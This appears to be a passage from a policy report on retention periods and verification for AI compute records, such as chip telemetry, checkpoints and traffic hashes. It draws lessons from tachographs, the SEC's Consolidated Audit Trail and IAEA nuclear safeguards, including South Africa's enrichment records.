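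If inspectors sample chips at random, each chip's memory has to hold its records of a run for as long afterward as inspectors may want to sample chips that took part. At the rate in Shavit's example, 771 draws a year from 100,000 chips, inspectors would read any given chip about once in 130 years. The records don't have to last that long, because inspectors only need to find some of the chips that took part in the run.

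EU officers can also query newer tachographs by radio as lorries pass, to help them choose which ones to stop. The query returns data such as the latest attempted security breach and the longest power cut, which officers must delete within three hours unless it suggests tampering. Inspectors could similarly use a short daily status message from each AI chip to choose which chips to read before their memory runs out.

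### Long runs and replaced boards

Tachograph rules mostly concern days and weeks, and a 56-day record contains many complete working days and several complete weeks. A 14-month AI training run, however, would be spread over at least five files if records were downloaded every 90 days, and a 365-day memory would no longer hold the first two months when the run ended. The operator therefore has to be able to join the files without gaps, which is easier if every hourly summary has a serial number.

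A grace period that is harmless for one driver can be dangerous when it applies to every chip in a cluster. A driver who loses a card may normally drive without one for up to 15 days, while keeping signed printouts of each journey. If 10,000 H100s ran without working meters for 15 days, they would accumulate 3.6 million chip-hours, more than a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs. A compute rule should limit the total unmetered chip-hours across a cluster as well as the days allowed for each chip.

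When a tachograph breaks, the workshop must be able to download its data and return them to the haulage firm. If the data can't be recovered, an approved workshop issues a certificate saying so and keeps a copy for at least two years. A repairer of AI boards could do the same, adding the chip's serial number and last known counter reading to the certificate. Two years would be too short, however, if an inspector might question the missing records three years after a model's release. The certificates should be kept for as long as the records they replace, and the inspector should receive copies, because an unusual number of failures in the same few months could indicate a hidden run.

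## What each level of detail proves and costs to store

A chip can hold years of hourly summaries, but more detailed records take up far more space. The table gives one year's volume of records for 100,000 chips. Prices are for storing one copy on hard disks at €500 per 28 TB, the early 2026 price that Cankaya and colleagues use. A petabyte (PB) is 1,000 TB.

| Record | Calculation for one year | Volume | Disks |
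|---|---|---|---|
| Usage totals | 100,000 chips × 8,760 hours × 1 kB | 0.9 TB | under €500 |
| Telemetry | 100,000 chips × 31.5 million seconds × 800 bytes | 2.5 PB | €45,000 |
| Hashes of weight snapshots | 3.65 million snapshots × 32 bytes | 117 MB | almost nothing |
| Copies of each chip's whole memory | 3.65 million copies × 80 GB | 290 PB | €5.2 million |
| Hashes of network traffic | 6.3 × 10¹⁵ messages × 32 bytes | 200 PB at most | €3.6 million |
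| The traffic itself | 6.3 × 10¹⁵ messages × 200 bytes | 1,260 PB at most | €22.5 million |

### Totals and telemetry

An inspector can use totals years later to check whether an operator's chips did enough computation for a run above a threshold. Totals show how busy the chips were, which might interest a competitor, but they contain nothing about the models or their users.

Telemetry is a regular record of a chip's physical state, such as power draw and temperature. It can help an inspector judge when a chip was training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* uses nine readings a second. At eight bytes each, these would take up 0.23 PB a year for the whole cluster, so the 800 bytes in the table are generous. The method was 98.2% accurate overall but only 43% to 87% accurate on the hardest disguised workloads. It also mistook about 3% of other work for training. In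 a cluster of 100,000 busy chips with no training, that could mean about 3,000 false alarms at once. Telemetry is therefore better for choosing which chips to investigate than for proving a violation.

The raw readings are worth keeping even after a classifier has labeled them, because a detector built in 2030 might catch a disguise that worked in 2027. The same researchers went through five rounds of inventing disguises and improving the detector. The classifier was almost as accurate with five seconds of data as with thirty, so the operator could keep only five seconds from each minute, which would cut 2.5 PB to about 0.2 PB.

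An operator may be able to fake readings from the chip itself. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) instead measures power draw with an external probe, ten million times a second. A classifier using these measurements distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. At two bytes per measurement, recording every chip continuously would produce 63,000 PB a year. But most of the useful signal was below 20 kHz, so 40,000 measurements a second should capture it. At that rate, one five-second recording per chip per hour would take only 0.35 PB a year.

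Detailed electrical recordings can also reveal more than the type of work. Researchers have worked out a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. But *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) warns that when customers share a chip, the software that divides it among them can prevent telemetry from showing who ran what. The cloud company should therefore keep its records of who had which chip for as long as it keeps the telemetry.

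### Weight snapshots and training transcripts

The 290 PB in the table is an upper bound because it is based on saving all 80 GB of each H100's memory every ten days, and weights fill only part of that memory. If a model has 405 billion two-byte weights and each copy is split across 128 chips, each chip holds 6.3 GB of weights, and a year of snapshots takes 23 PB. The upper bound is higher for newer chips with more memory. Nvidia's B200 has 192 GB, which would raise it to about 700 PB.

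Snapshots and their training transcripts make it possible to answer the most detailed questions, such as whether the training data included a banned dataset, but the operator has to protect the secrets in these records for as long as it keeps them.

To resume training from a checkpoint, one of the full copies of the model in a transcript, an inspector needs more than the weights. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a method for auditing fine-tuning, also saves the optimizer's running averages (usually two numbers for each weight), the state of the random number generator and the position in the training data. At four bytes per number, a checkpoint of the 405-billion-weight model takes about 4.9 TB. Saving one every hour for 89 days, as long as Llama 3.1-405B's run lasted, would take 10 PB and cost about €190,000 in disks. Saving one a day would take 0.4 PB and cost less than €8,000.

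Storing fewer states means that inspections require more computation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* explains that an auditor can reconstruct missing states from earlier ones, but has to repeat the computation. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. If the inspector's trusted cluster had 1,000 of the same chips, it would need about 16 hours to repeat one hour of training and 16 days to repeat one day.

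Even a small audit can take a substantial share of the original training time. In a test on a model with 7 billion weights, *ReplayAudit* drew ten training steps at random after the records had been sealed, and stopped at the eighth. The audit took about 145 seconds, including loading the model, compared with 363 seconds for the training.

### The network-hash proposal

Cankaya and colleagues based the storage estimate for their traffic-hashing device on a cluster that serves a language model to customers. Its 100,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second all year, or 200 million a second in total. They assume the operator sends every token separately, in a message with about 200 bytes of formatting, and that the device hashes every message. That gives the 1,260 PB of plain data and 200 PB of hashes in the table.

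These are worst-case assumptions, and the estimate also ignores compression. According to the paper, better data management should cut the volume by several orders of magnitude. A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 fits in three bytes, so the output tokens alone would take only about 19 PB a year. The operator would need to rebuild the original messages exactly, or their hashes wouldn't match.

The saving may be smaller if prompts are long. The estimate excludes prompts because they are small compared with 200 bytes of formatting per output token. But in the paper's pessimistic case, where prompts are 20 times as long as outputs, prompts would take 380 PB a year at three bytes per token. Chat systems often resend the whole conversation with each new message, so much of that could be repeated text, which the operator could store once.

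Hashing messages in groups of 100 would also save space, reducing the hashes from 200 PB to 2 PB. But if a group is too large, checking its hash takes too much work. In the paper's extreme example, one hash covers a month of traffic, and the inspector would have to repeat the whole month's computation to check it.

Grouping also prevents the inspector from guessing short texts by hashing likely candidates. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could try 5.2 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month, enough to guess almost seven tokens if each has about 1,000 plausible choices. Ten years of guessing would add less than one token, because each extra token multiplies the work by 1,000. They recommend at least ten tokens per message, which should be enough even if the inspector keeps the hashes for decades.

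With the full traffic, an inspector can check what a model told a customer and whether the declared model produced that answer. The traffic is weaker evidence about training, because the taps don't capture what passes between chips inside the building. An operator could also hide the results of a secret training run in ordinary answers. The paper estimates that an operator with 200,000 chips could smuggle out a 1 TB model this way in under three days if inspectors have to tolerate small differences when they repeat a computation. Storing all this traffic would cost the operator money and reduce its customers' privacy, since the traffic includes everything they typed.

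### What ten years of storage would cost

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storing the plain data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of a data centre that size. That covers 45,000 disks, enough for one copy of one year's traffic. It doesn't cover the hashes, the servers that hold the disks, electricity or staff.

Keeping records for ten years would cost much more. Suppose the operator replaces every disk after five years and keeps two copies in case one fails. Each year's traffic then needs four sets of disks over the decade, which cost €90 million at constant prices. If annual traffic stays the same for ten years and the operator keeps each year's traffic for ten years, the disks cost €900 million in total. The operator could cut this by spreading spare data across many disks instead of making a full second copy, and disk prices may fall, but "under 1%" is still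 not a safe estimate for a ten-year rule.

On the same assumptions, ten years of telemetry would cost €1.8 million to store, and ten years of whole-memory copies would cost €210 million. For hourly totals, the disks would cost too little to matter.

### Hashes without their originals

A hash can show that a record is unchanged only if someone still has the record. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, builds this requirement into a system for checking AI workflows with several steps, such as a search followed by a model's answer. The party that runs each step publishes hashes of the step's input, output, context (such as the model version and random seed) and rules for checking the result.

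Anyone who later brings a challenge needs all four originals. If any one is missing, the check returns "UNAVAILABLE" and nobody repeats the computation. In Alimoğlu's 15 trials with the input, the output or the rules missing, the check gave the right answer every time. The trials show that the logic works, but not how often an inspector would catch a dishonest operator.

An item might be missing because the operator refused to provide it, the network failed, or the challenger made a mistake, and the system can't distinguish these causes. A compute rule therefore has to specify who bears the risk. During the retention period, it could treat missing originals as a violation unless the operator can show a good reason. After that period, missing originals are not evidence of a violation.

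Alimoğlu includes the length of the retention period in the hashed rules, so the operator can't shorten it later. The period starts when a public ledger records the hashes, so an operator can prevent it from starting by not submitting a hash it doesn't want recorded. A compute rule would also need a deadline for submitting hashes.

A hash can still be useful after the operator deletes the original if somebody else has a copy. For example, if a former employee hands over a training log in 2032, a matching hash from 2028 shows that nobody has edited the log since. The hash may also help if an inspector can recreate the original exactly from other records.

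Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that a model's answers can often be reproduced exactly. Repeated runs gave identical results when they used the same chip model, software versions, number format, division of work among chips and batch size (how many requests the chip processed together). The exceptions came from a few routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. The batch size is one extra number for each pass through the model, so it takes very little storage.

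Cankaya also built software that reproduces the arithmetic of several Nvidia chips, including the A100 and H100, on an ordinary processor. An inspector in 2036 might therefore be able to check a computation from 2027 after the original chips are gone. Cankaya has tested a full pass only on a model with 4 billion weights, and hasn't shown that the software can reproduce training.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a longer list of what an exact repeat requires, including driver versions, the order of requests and the contents of the cache. According to the paper, the results may not match even then. An operator should keep copies of the software as well as its version numbers, because a supplier may have withdrawn an old version before an inspection.

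If exact repetition fails, a verifier can make an approximate comparison instead. *DiFR* (2025) saves a few numbers from the model's internal calculations for each token, and the verifier compares them with those from a rerun. Saving more numbers per token improves detection but takes more space. At eight bytes per token, the cluster in the table would produce about 50 PB a year. The verifier still needs the original prompts for the rerun.

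### Deleting detail in stages

Thinning means deleting the bulkiest and most sensitive records first while keeping totals and hashes. Each stage of deletion makes some checks impossible, so a rule should specify which checks will be lost and when. The table shows one possible order. How long each stage should last depends on the delays discussed earlier.

| Stage | What the operator deletes | What an inspector can no longer do | What remains possible |
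|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All but a random sample of traffic | Look up a particular conversation | Estimate how often records are false |
| 2 | Most checkpoints | Repeat short parts of a run | Repeat longer parts at greater cost |
| 3 | Training data and remaining checkpoints | Find out what the model learned from | Look for signs of training in telemetry |
| 4 | Telemetry | Apply a better classifier to old readings | Check totals and verify copies held by others |

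Random sampling is a good way to reduce the amount of traffic stored. Baker and colleagues suggest taps that log only random samples of the data entering and leaving AI chips. Keeping one conversation in 10,000 would reduce the 1,260 PB to about 0.13 PB, and an inspector would still have far more than the 3,200 records needed for the 96% chance of detection described earlier. But the sample is nearly useless for detecting rare violations. If only 100 conversations in a year broke a rule, there is a 99% chance that the sample includes none of them. The sample must also be chosen at random after the operator has submitted the hashes, or the operator could falsify only the records that nobody will keep.

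In stage 2, an operator might want to delete the optimizer's running averages, which make up two-thirds of a checkpoint. An inspector could still test the remaining weights to see what the model could do at that point in training, but couldn't resume training from them.

The way an operator hashes records limits which ones it can delete later. If one hash covers a whole day of telemetry, deleting any part of that day makes the hash impossible to check. A hash tree avoids this problem. The operator hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash is left. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (Kao, 2025) gives an example of a tree that covers 4,096 records. The operator could delete 4,095 of them and still prove that the remaining one is genuine, using only that record and 12 other hashes, which take 384 bytes.

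The small records that are kept longest can also reveal information through their length. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, notes that an unusually long entry in a medical log may indicate an image or a long clinical note. Kao proposes making every entry the same size. One version uses eight hashes and a signature, which take up 320 bytes. A million such entries a day would take about 117 GB a year.

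Thinning can't be undone, which is why the inspector should verify the totals, as suggested earlier, before the operator deletes the detailed records.

### How signatures and hardware keys age

A digital signature may stop proving that a record is genuine before the record's retention period ends. Most signatures today rely on mathematical problems that a powerful enough quantum computer could solve. Someone with such a computer could work out a private key from the public one and sign false records with old dates. In what Kao calls "harvest now, forge later," an attacker copies genuine records today and waits for the means to forge others like them.

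Operators can start by adding a second, quantum-resistant signature to new records. Kao compares several such signatures. A common signature today takes 64 bytes, while ML-DSA-65, a quantum-resistant one, takes 3,309. Adding an ML-DSA-65 signature to every hourly summary would increase the storage for 100,000 chips from 0.9 TB to about 3.8 TB a year, still very little.

For older records, someone can add a new signature on top of the old one. Kao puts the speed at about 5,000 ML-DSA-65 signatures a second on one processor core. At that speed, re-signing a year of hourly summaries one by one would take about two days. Grouping the summaries into hash trees of 4,096 and signing each tree once would take less than a minute, plus the time to compute the hashes. Kao's employer makes a record system of this kind, but the calculation doesn't depend on its product.

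A trusted service has to re-sign records before anyone can forge the old signatures. Suppose a chip signs a record in 2028, the service checks and re-signs it in 2032, and quantum computers can forge the original kind of signature from 2036. The record is still good evidence, because the second signature shows that it existed in 2032. If the service waits until 2037, nobody can tell whether the record dates from 2028 or 2036. The service also has to be independent, because an operator that re-signs its own records could alter them first.

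The private key built into a chip can also be extracted. The operator has physical access to the chip for years, and Shavit notes that an attacker with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections. Anyone who has the key can sign false records with any date. The best protection is for the inspector to receive hashes soon after the chip creates the records. If a key leaks in 2034, the inspector can still trust records whose hashes arrived in 2028, but should reject old records that first appear after the leak.

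If a chip's signing method is fixed in its circuits, nobody can upgrade it, but a separate server could add a quantum-resistant signature each day when it downloads the chip's records. The inspector must also keep the public keys of scrapped chips, or nobody will be able to check the original signatures. At 32 bytes each, the keys for 100,000 chips take up about 3 MB.

Hash functions may also weaken over time, although quantum computers threaten them less than they threaten today's signatures. If a hash function became unsafe, the operator would have to hash the original records again with a newer one before the next stage of thinning, because it couldn't rehash records it had already deleted.

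## Keeping records searchable, with securities audit trails as model

An operator can keep all its records for the full retention period and still store them so poorly that they take an inspector months to search. US securities rules address this by specifying how easily regulators must be able to access a record, as well as how long it must be kept. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has one rule for the records that brokers keep and another for a central database of orders and trades.

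### Brokers' own records

Rule 17a-4 sets two main retention periods for brokers, according to eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*. Brokers must keep core financial records, such as the daily log of purchases and sales, for six years, and most other records, including business emails, for three. Both kinds must stay in an easily accessible place for the first two years. Some periods start at a later event. For example, brokers must keep the terms of a customer's account until six years after the account closes.

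The rule doesn't define "easily accessible", but it is stricter about electronic records. The broker must be able to produce electronic records of any age immediately when a regulator asks, in a format people can read and in one computers can process. The broker also needs a backup or some other way to provide access if the main system fails.

To protect electronic records from tampering, brokers can use either storage that nobody can overwrite or erase or, under an amendment published in the Federal Register (2022), a system that logs every change. The log must show when someone changed or deleted a record and, where applicable, who did it, and the system must be able to recreate the original. The second option would suit compute records. An operator who gave a training run the wrong label could correct it, and an inspector could still see the original label. But since the operator would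 also run the logging system, the inspector should receive hashes of the records.

Rule 17a-4 also covers brokers that go out of business or refuse to cooperate. A senior executive or an outside party must promise in writing to supply the records if the broker doesn't. A cloud company that stores the records can instead promise not to obstruct regulators or a trustee winding up the broker. A broker that leaves the business must keep its records for the rest of the required period. A compute rule could use similar terms for the start-up described earlier that failed and left its logs on rented storage, although someone would still have to pay for the storage.

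Under Article 16(7) of MiFID II, a 2014 EU directive, investment firms must keep recordings of calls and electronic messages about client orders for five years, or for up to seven if the national regulator asks. The regulator has to ask before the five years are over, or the firm may already have deleted the recordings.

### One order in the Consolidated Audit Trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a central database of orders and trades in US shares and options. The SEC required it after the "flash crash" of 2010, which briefly wiped nearly $1 trillion off share values, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. Before CAT, regulators could spend days or even months combining data from different sources into a usable form.

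The SEC adopted Rule 613, which created the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), in 2012. The rule requires that regulators be able to search the data electronically, without manual retrieval, for at least five years. The exchanges' plan for the system, which the SEC approved in 2016, raised the minimum to six years.

Suppose a customer asks a broker to buy 1,000 shares on a Monday. Under the current deadlines, given in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026), the order goes through these steps:

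1. The broker records the order's terms and time, gives it a number and reports it to CAT.
2. The broker sends the order to an exchange and reports doing so. The exchange reports receiving it.
3. The exchange matches the order with a seller's and reports the trade.
4. CAT's operator checks the reports and tells the firms about errors. Reports and corrections that arrive after 8 a.m. on Friday count as late.
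5. The operator uses the firms' order numbers to join the reports into a chain and gives the whole chain a single identifier.
6. By 8 a.m. on Tuesday of the following week, regulators can search the corrected and linked data.

A regulator investigating a suspicious price rise could then ask for every order in that share during the hour before it. The results would include orders from many brokers, with anonymised customer identifiers. In January 2026, the SEC ended the reporting of customers' names, addresses and birth dates to CAT, so the regulator would have to ask the broker for the identity of the customer behind a particular order.

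In an emergency, regulators can read the unlinked data starting Wednesday morning and ask for it to be linked before Tuesday. Early linking generally takes up to 14 hours and may cost $8,000 to $12,000 each time. In the year before the amendment, firms reported only 0.82% of events late, but the SEC still requires the operator to link late records at least once a quarter, for trades from the past three years. It rejected a proposal to stop linking them, because even a small share of unlinked records could distort an analysis.

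### Data volumes and shorter retention periods

CAT has grown far larger than forecast. It recorded 109 trillion events in 2022 and 154 trillion in 2024. Its operator expected it to hold 820 to 830 petabytes in 2025, compared with an original estimate of 29. The SEC had predicted running costs of $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was about $249 million. By November, savings had cut that budget to $188 million, of which $122 million was for cloud fees. Mondaq's *The CAT's Ninth Life* puts the 2026 budget at about $156 million.

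Hard disks for one copy of 825 petabytes would cost only about €15 million at the price used in the previous section. CAT's cloud fees cover processing, testing and searching as well as storage, but they still suggest that disk prices are a poor guide to the cost of keeping a large set of records searchable.

To save money, the SEC has allowed CAT to keep less data, and for less time:

| Rule or change | Most orders and trades | Market makers' options quotes |
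|---|---|---|
| Rule 613, 2012 | At least 5 years, searchable | The same |
| CAT plan, 2016 | At least 6 years, searchable | The same |
| Relief of September 2025 | 5 years, with slower storage allowed after 3 | 1 year |
| Amendment of March 2026 | 3 years, searchable | 6 months |

Options quotes from market makers, firms that continually offer to buy and sell, make up about 44% of CAT's transaction volume, so keeping them for less time saves a lot. The 2026 amendment also lets the operator delete intermediate versions of the data after 15 days and withdraw an online search form. Regulators can still write their own database queries or extract data in bulk. A compute regulator whose staff can't do this would need to budget for a search tool.

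### The dispute over three years

The SEC acknowledges that regulators sometimes need data more than three years old, partly because the limitation period for securities fraud is generally five years. It still approved the shorter period because regulators use older data much less and storing it is expensive. From January to November 2025, only 750 of 38,028 requests made with one search tool, about 2%, concerned trades more than three years old.

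But the number of requests doesn't measure how much the evidence mattered. The exchanges' joint company, CAT LLC, estimated that moving data to cheaper, slower storage after three years and deleting them after five would save $7.2 to $9.8 million a year. Deleting everything after three years would save $8.8 to $12 million. Archiving achieves about four-fifths of that saving. Deleting after three years adds only about $2 million a year, or roughly $2,500 for each old request made with that tool. I think keeping the archive would have been the better choice.

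After CAT data is deleted, regulators will have to rely on copies they have downloaded or ask the firms for their records. Exchanges must keep their records for five years, but brokers may delete much of their order information after three. A regulator investigating a four-year-old fraud might therefore have the exchanges' data but not the brokers' records of how the orders reached the exchanges. Someone would also have to link the remaining records again, which CAT was meant to make unnecessary.

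*SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool* (Corso, 2026) reports that the exchanges told the SEC there is "no realistic fallback" for CAT. But they said they don't generally expect to need data more than three years old. They have a financial reason to prefer a smaller database because they fund it, although they often pass the cost on to brokers, according to Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail*. The same article says Citadel Securities won a lawsuit over the funding in 2025. The SEC approved a revised funding model in March 2026.

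Brokers worry that deleting data will shift costs to them. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), which represents them, told the SEC that deletion would save nothing overall if regulators then asked brokers for the deleted data. The association suggested slower, cheaper storage instead. SIFMA also argues, in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, that the SEC should pay for the system from its own budget.

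Privacy critics object to collecting the data at all. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, defends people's right to trade "unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing", according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection*. A shorter retention period reduces the data that someone could steal or misuse, but it doesn't answer her objection, because CAT would still record everyone's trades.

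On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to run the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) itself. According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the proposal would replace Rule 613 with a new rule that requires exchanges and brokers to keep records of what they report for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. Congress would fund CAT, and the SEC would recover the money through fees on the exchanges, which would probably pass them on to brokers and investors.

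### Retrieval deadlines for compute records

A compute rule should set a separate deadline for producing each kind of record, because a feasible deadline depends on how much data there is and how the operator stores it. A year of hourly totals for 100,000 chips fits on one disk, so an operator could reasonably provide them within a day.

A year of telemetry for the same cluster fills about 90 disks of 28 terabytes. At 250 megabytes a second, reading one disk takes about 31 hours. An operator who keeps the disks on a shelf and can read ten at a time would need about 12 days to read them all. The operator could meet a two-week deadline this way, but would need all 90 disks connected at once to meet a two-day deadline. With an index by date and chip, the operator could answer most requests much faster by reading only the relevant parts.

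Slow retrieval doesn't have to lengthen the retention period if the request itself stops deletion, as it does under the US export rules.

A short deadline also gives a dishonest operator less time to invent records. The inspector should request a few old records every year, even when nothing seems wrong, to check that the archive is still readable.

### Clocks and identifiers

CAT depends on synchronised clocks. If an exchange's clock is two seconds behind a broker's, the exchange can appear to receive an order before the broker sent it. The November proposal would keep the existing clock requirements and extend some of them to exchanges.

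How accurate the timestamps in compute records need to be depends on how the records are used. If the clocks of 10,000 chips are all five minutes wrong, about 830 chip-hours appear in the wrong hour, which hardly matters in a large run of millions of chip-hours. But in telemetry, a five-minute error could make a short burst of training look like part of the job before or after it. For telemetry with a reading every second, clocks should agree to within about a second. Chips should also record every clock adjustment, because an operator who set a clock back could create two different records for the same hour.

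Common identifiers matter more for adding up compute. A long training run may stop and restart many times after hardware failures, and the cluster's software may treat each restart as a new job. The cloud company may know the run by an account number and the developer by a project name. CAT shows that these records don't all need the same number from the start, as long as each includes one that links it to the next.

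Linking each record to the saved weights the run started from, as already suggested for reused base models, would also work for restarts. If a 90-day run restarted every three days, an inspector could join its 30 job records and add up their compute. A missing link in the middle would make it look like two 45-day runs, each possibly below a FLOP threshold. As with CAT's late records, an operator should be able to add a missing link later, but the record should show when the link was added.

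### Cost pressure on the retention period

CAT's retention period fell from six years to three within six months, mostly to save money, even though the limitation period was still five years. The same could happen to compute records if keeping them costs more than the regulator expected.

The risk is greatest for the bulkiest records. A cluster of 100,000 chips produces 876 million hourly summaries a year. CAT recorded about 176,000 times as many events in 2024, so a searchable database of summaries should cost very little. But a year's copies of all network traffic could take up more space than CAT's whole archive, on the worst-case estimate in the previous section.

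The separate periods suggested earlier for totals and details would help here, because a budget cut aimed at the expensive records would otherwise shorten the period for the cheap ones too. The rule should also set a minimum period for totals and hashes that the regulator can't waive to save money. It should require operators to consider slower storage before anyone shortens a period, since moving records to slower storage gave CAT most of the available savings.

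### Training runs with only one party

When a broker sends an order to an exchange, both report it to CAT, a cross-check that many compute records would lack. The broker can't hide the order by leaving it out unless the exchange leaves it out too, and regulators can use mismatches to decide where to look. In April 2026, the SEC asked whether to narrow this two-sided reporting to save money.

An operator who trains a model on its own chips may be the only party that knows about the run. If it omits the run from its records, no other report will show the gap, however good the search tools are. Runs on rented chips are easier to check, because the cloud company and the developer can report separately and an inspector can compare the chip-hours. This comparison is less reliable if one company owns the other or both want to hide the run.

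An electricity supplier can partly check the reports of operators that own their chips. At about 700 watts each, 10,000 H100s draw 7 megawatts before cooling, so the supplier's meter readings could disprove a claim that the chips were idle for a month. The readings couldn't show whether the chips were training a model or answering users' questions. A tamper-resistant meter in each chip could be a second source of reports, but only for chips on the inspector's list.

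## Dividing custody between operator and inspector, with nuclear safeguards as model

When only the operator has a record of a training run, the inspector needs part of that record early, before the operator has a reason to change it. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with this problem since the 1970s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert uranium or plutonium from civil use to bombs, and it relies heavily on records that the plants keep. The standard agreement for these checks under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the IAEA's INFCIRC/153, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972).

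### What the plant, the state and the IAEA each hold

INFCIRC/153 divides nuclear sites into material balance areas, in which staff can measure everything that enters and leaves. For each area, the plant keeps two kinds of records. Accounting records list every batch of material, every movement and every correction. Operating records show how staff got those numbers, including how they calibrated the instruments, how they took inventory and what they did to find the cause of a loss.

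Paragraph 53 requires countries to ensure that both kinds are kept for "at least five years", without specifying when that period starts. The American version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements* (2014), puts the same duty on the plant's licence holder and also doesn't specify a starting event.

The state uses these records to send summaries to the IAEA. It must report each month's movements within 30 days of the end of the month, and send a material balance within 30 days of each stocktake. The balance ends with this sum:

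**material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock**

If a plant starts with 100 kg, receives 40 kg, ships 30 kg and then finds 108 kg in its stores, 2 kg are unaccounted for. Compute accounting leaves a similar remainder when verified jobs don't account for all of a cluster's chip-hours.

The IAEA combines the reports into an inventory of all the country's nuclear material and sends the country its figures for each area twice a year. The agreement requires the IAEA to maintain this inventory but sets no period for keeping the reports behind it. Since every later figure builds on the first report, the IAEA has good reason to keep all the reports for as long as the country belongs to the treaty. This is an inference, not a published retention period.

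A state can keep sensitive plant designs in the country by asking the IAEA to examine them on the state's premises, as long as they remain available for further examination. Shavit and Cankaya's group would treat an AI operator's original records in much the same way.

The monthly reports would be too slow for compute. The IAEA may not hear of a movement of nuclear material on 1 March until 30 April. In those 60 days, a cluster of 10,000 H100s at peak speed could complete five runs of 10²⁵ FLOP each. Under a treaty, the government that passes on the reports may also be breaking the rules, so hashes should go straight from the operator to the treaty's inspector, preferably every day.

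### South Africa's production records

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, and its safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September. Its Pilot Enrichment Plant near Pretoria had started up at the end of 1974 and had produced highly enriched uranium (HEU), with interruptions, from January 1978 to November 1989. HEU is uranium in which at least 20% of the atoms are U-235, the isotope needed for bombs. The IAEA's members asked the agency to check that South Africa had declared everything, so the agency had to reconstruct what the plant had produced since it opened.

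The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) notes that safeguards agreements require only five years of records. Many of the South African records went back to the mid-1970s and "fortunately, had not been destroyed". If the plant had kept only five years of records, they would have begun in September 1986 and missed about two-thirds of the months in which it produced HEU, based on the operating dates in Cochran's *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (1994).

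South Africa still kept the exact amount secret in 2019, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019). Albright (2015), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa*, estimates that the plant produced about 990 kg of HEU, averaging 68% U-235, and that the country still had over 800 kg in 1991. Cochran estimates production at 735 kg, but expresses it as uranium with 90% U-235. The two production estimates differ by only about 10 kg in U-235 content, at 673 and 662 kg.

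The inspectors checked records at random and looked closely at periods when output had changed. They compared material transfers, feed and product registers, the running times of the plant's stages, and electricity use since 1980. These records agreed with one another and with the declared HEU. But the amount of U-235 that had entered the plant did not match the total that had come out.

The depleted uranium left over from enrichment was the most likely cause. The plant's managers assigned it little financial value and had no formal programme to check the measurements. Cochran puts the total at about 371 tonnes, with an average U-235 content of 0.456% and an uncertainty of 0.071 percentage points. Across 371 tonnes, that uncertainty amounts to 263 kg of U-235. South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation published twice that figure, 526 kg, as the uncertainty in its HEU account.

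The mismatch was much smaller. Cochran infers from the corporation's public statements that the declared HEU contained 88 to 105 kg less U-235 than the calculation implied. By Albright's figures, each South African weapon core held about 48 kg of U-235, so the difference was enough for about two bombs. Measurement error could have explained all of it, but could equally have hidden a theft of that size.

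The inspectors made four more visits. They went back over particular periods of operation and shutdown with the corporation's staff, and studied technical reports on chemical losses inside the plant. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), this greatly reduced the mismatch, and a separate check found that the amount of HEU the plant could have produced was also consistent with the declaration. South Africa gave the IAEA copies of several thousand operating records. In an article about the work, von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, all current or former IAEA officials, wrote that much depended on South Africa opening its closed plants and archives.

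Some of the work took years. A mismatch at a second plant, which produced only low-enriched uranium, was still unresolved in September 1993. According to Albright, inspectors later measured small amounts of HEU in thousands of waste drums, which slightly raised the declared stock. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* reports that the IAEA first concluded in its statement for 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use. That was 19 years after the safeguards agreement, although South Africa did not accept the wider inspections required for such a conclusion until 2002.

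### Correct totals and an undisclosed purpose

On 24 March 1993, President de Klerk announced that South Africa had once had nuclear weapons. It had completed six and made the core of a seventh. Six months earlier, the IAEA had reported finding no sign that the country's declared inventory was incomplete, and its report did not mention any weapons programme.

South Africa's inventory could be correct because the country had melted down the weapons' uranium and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation before the agreement took effect. The IAEA confirmed this by auditing the transfer records. (The Belfer Center summary instead attributes the final match to counting highly enriched uranium that South Africa had not previously reported, but the IAEA's own report from the time seems more reliable.) Similarly, an AI operator's chip-hours could balance even if its job labels were false.

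South Africa had destroyed most of the weapons programme's classified documents by the day before the announcement. Inspectors still found log books showing how workers had built the weapons and records of HEU transfers detailed enough to compare with the corporation's accounts. But nobody had recorded the natural and depleted uranium that went into the programme, because the staff thought of it as ordinary metal.

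The poor measurements at the plant and this missing record both concerned material that managers considered almost worthless. AI operators may likewise keep careful records of the chip-hours they bill to customers but poor records of failed runs and internal tests. A rule should therefore specify which records operators must keep, rather than rely on those they keep for business reasons.

### North Korea's plutonium declaration

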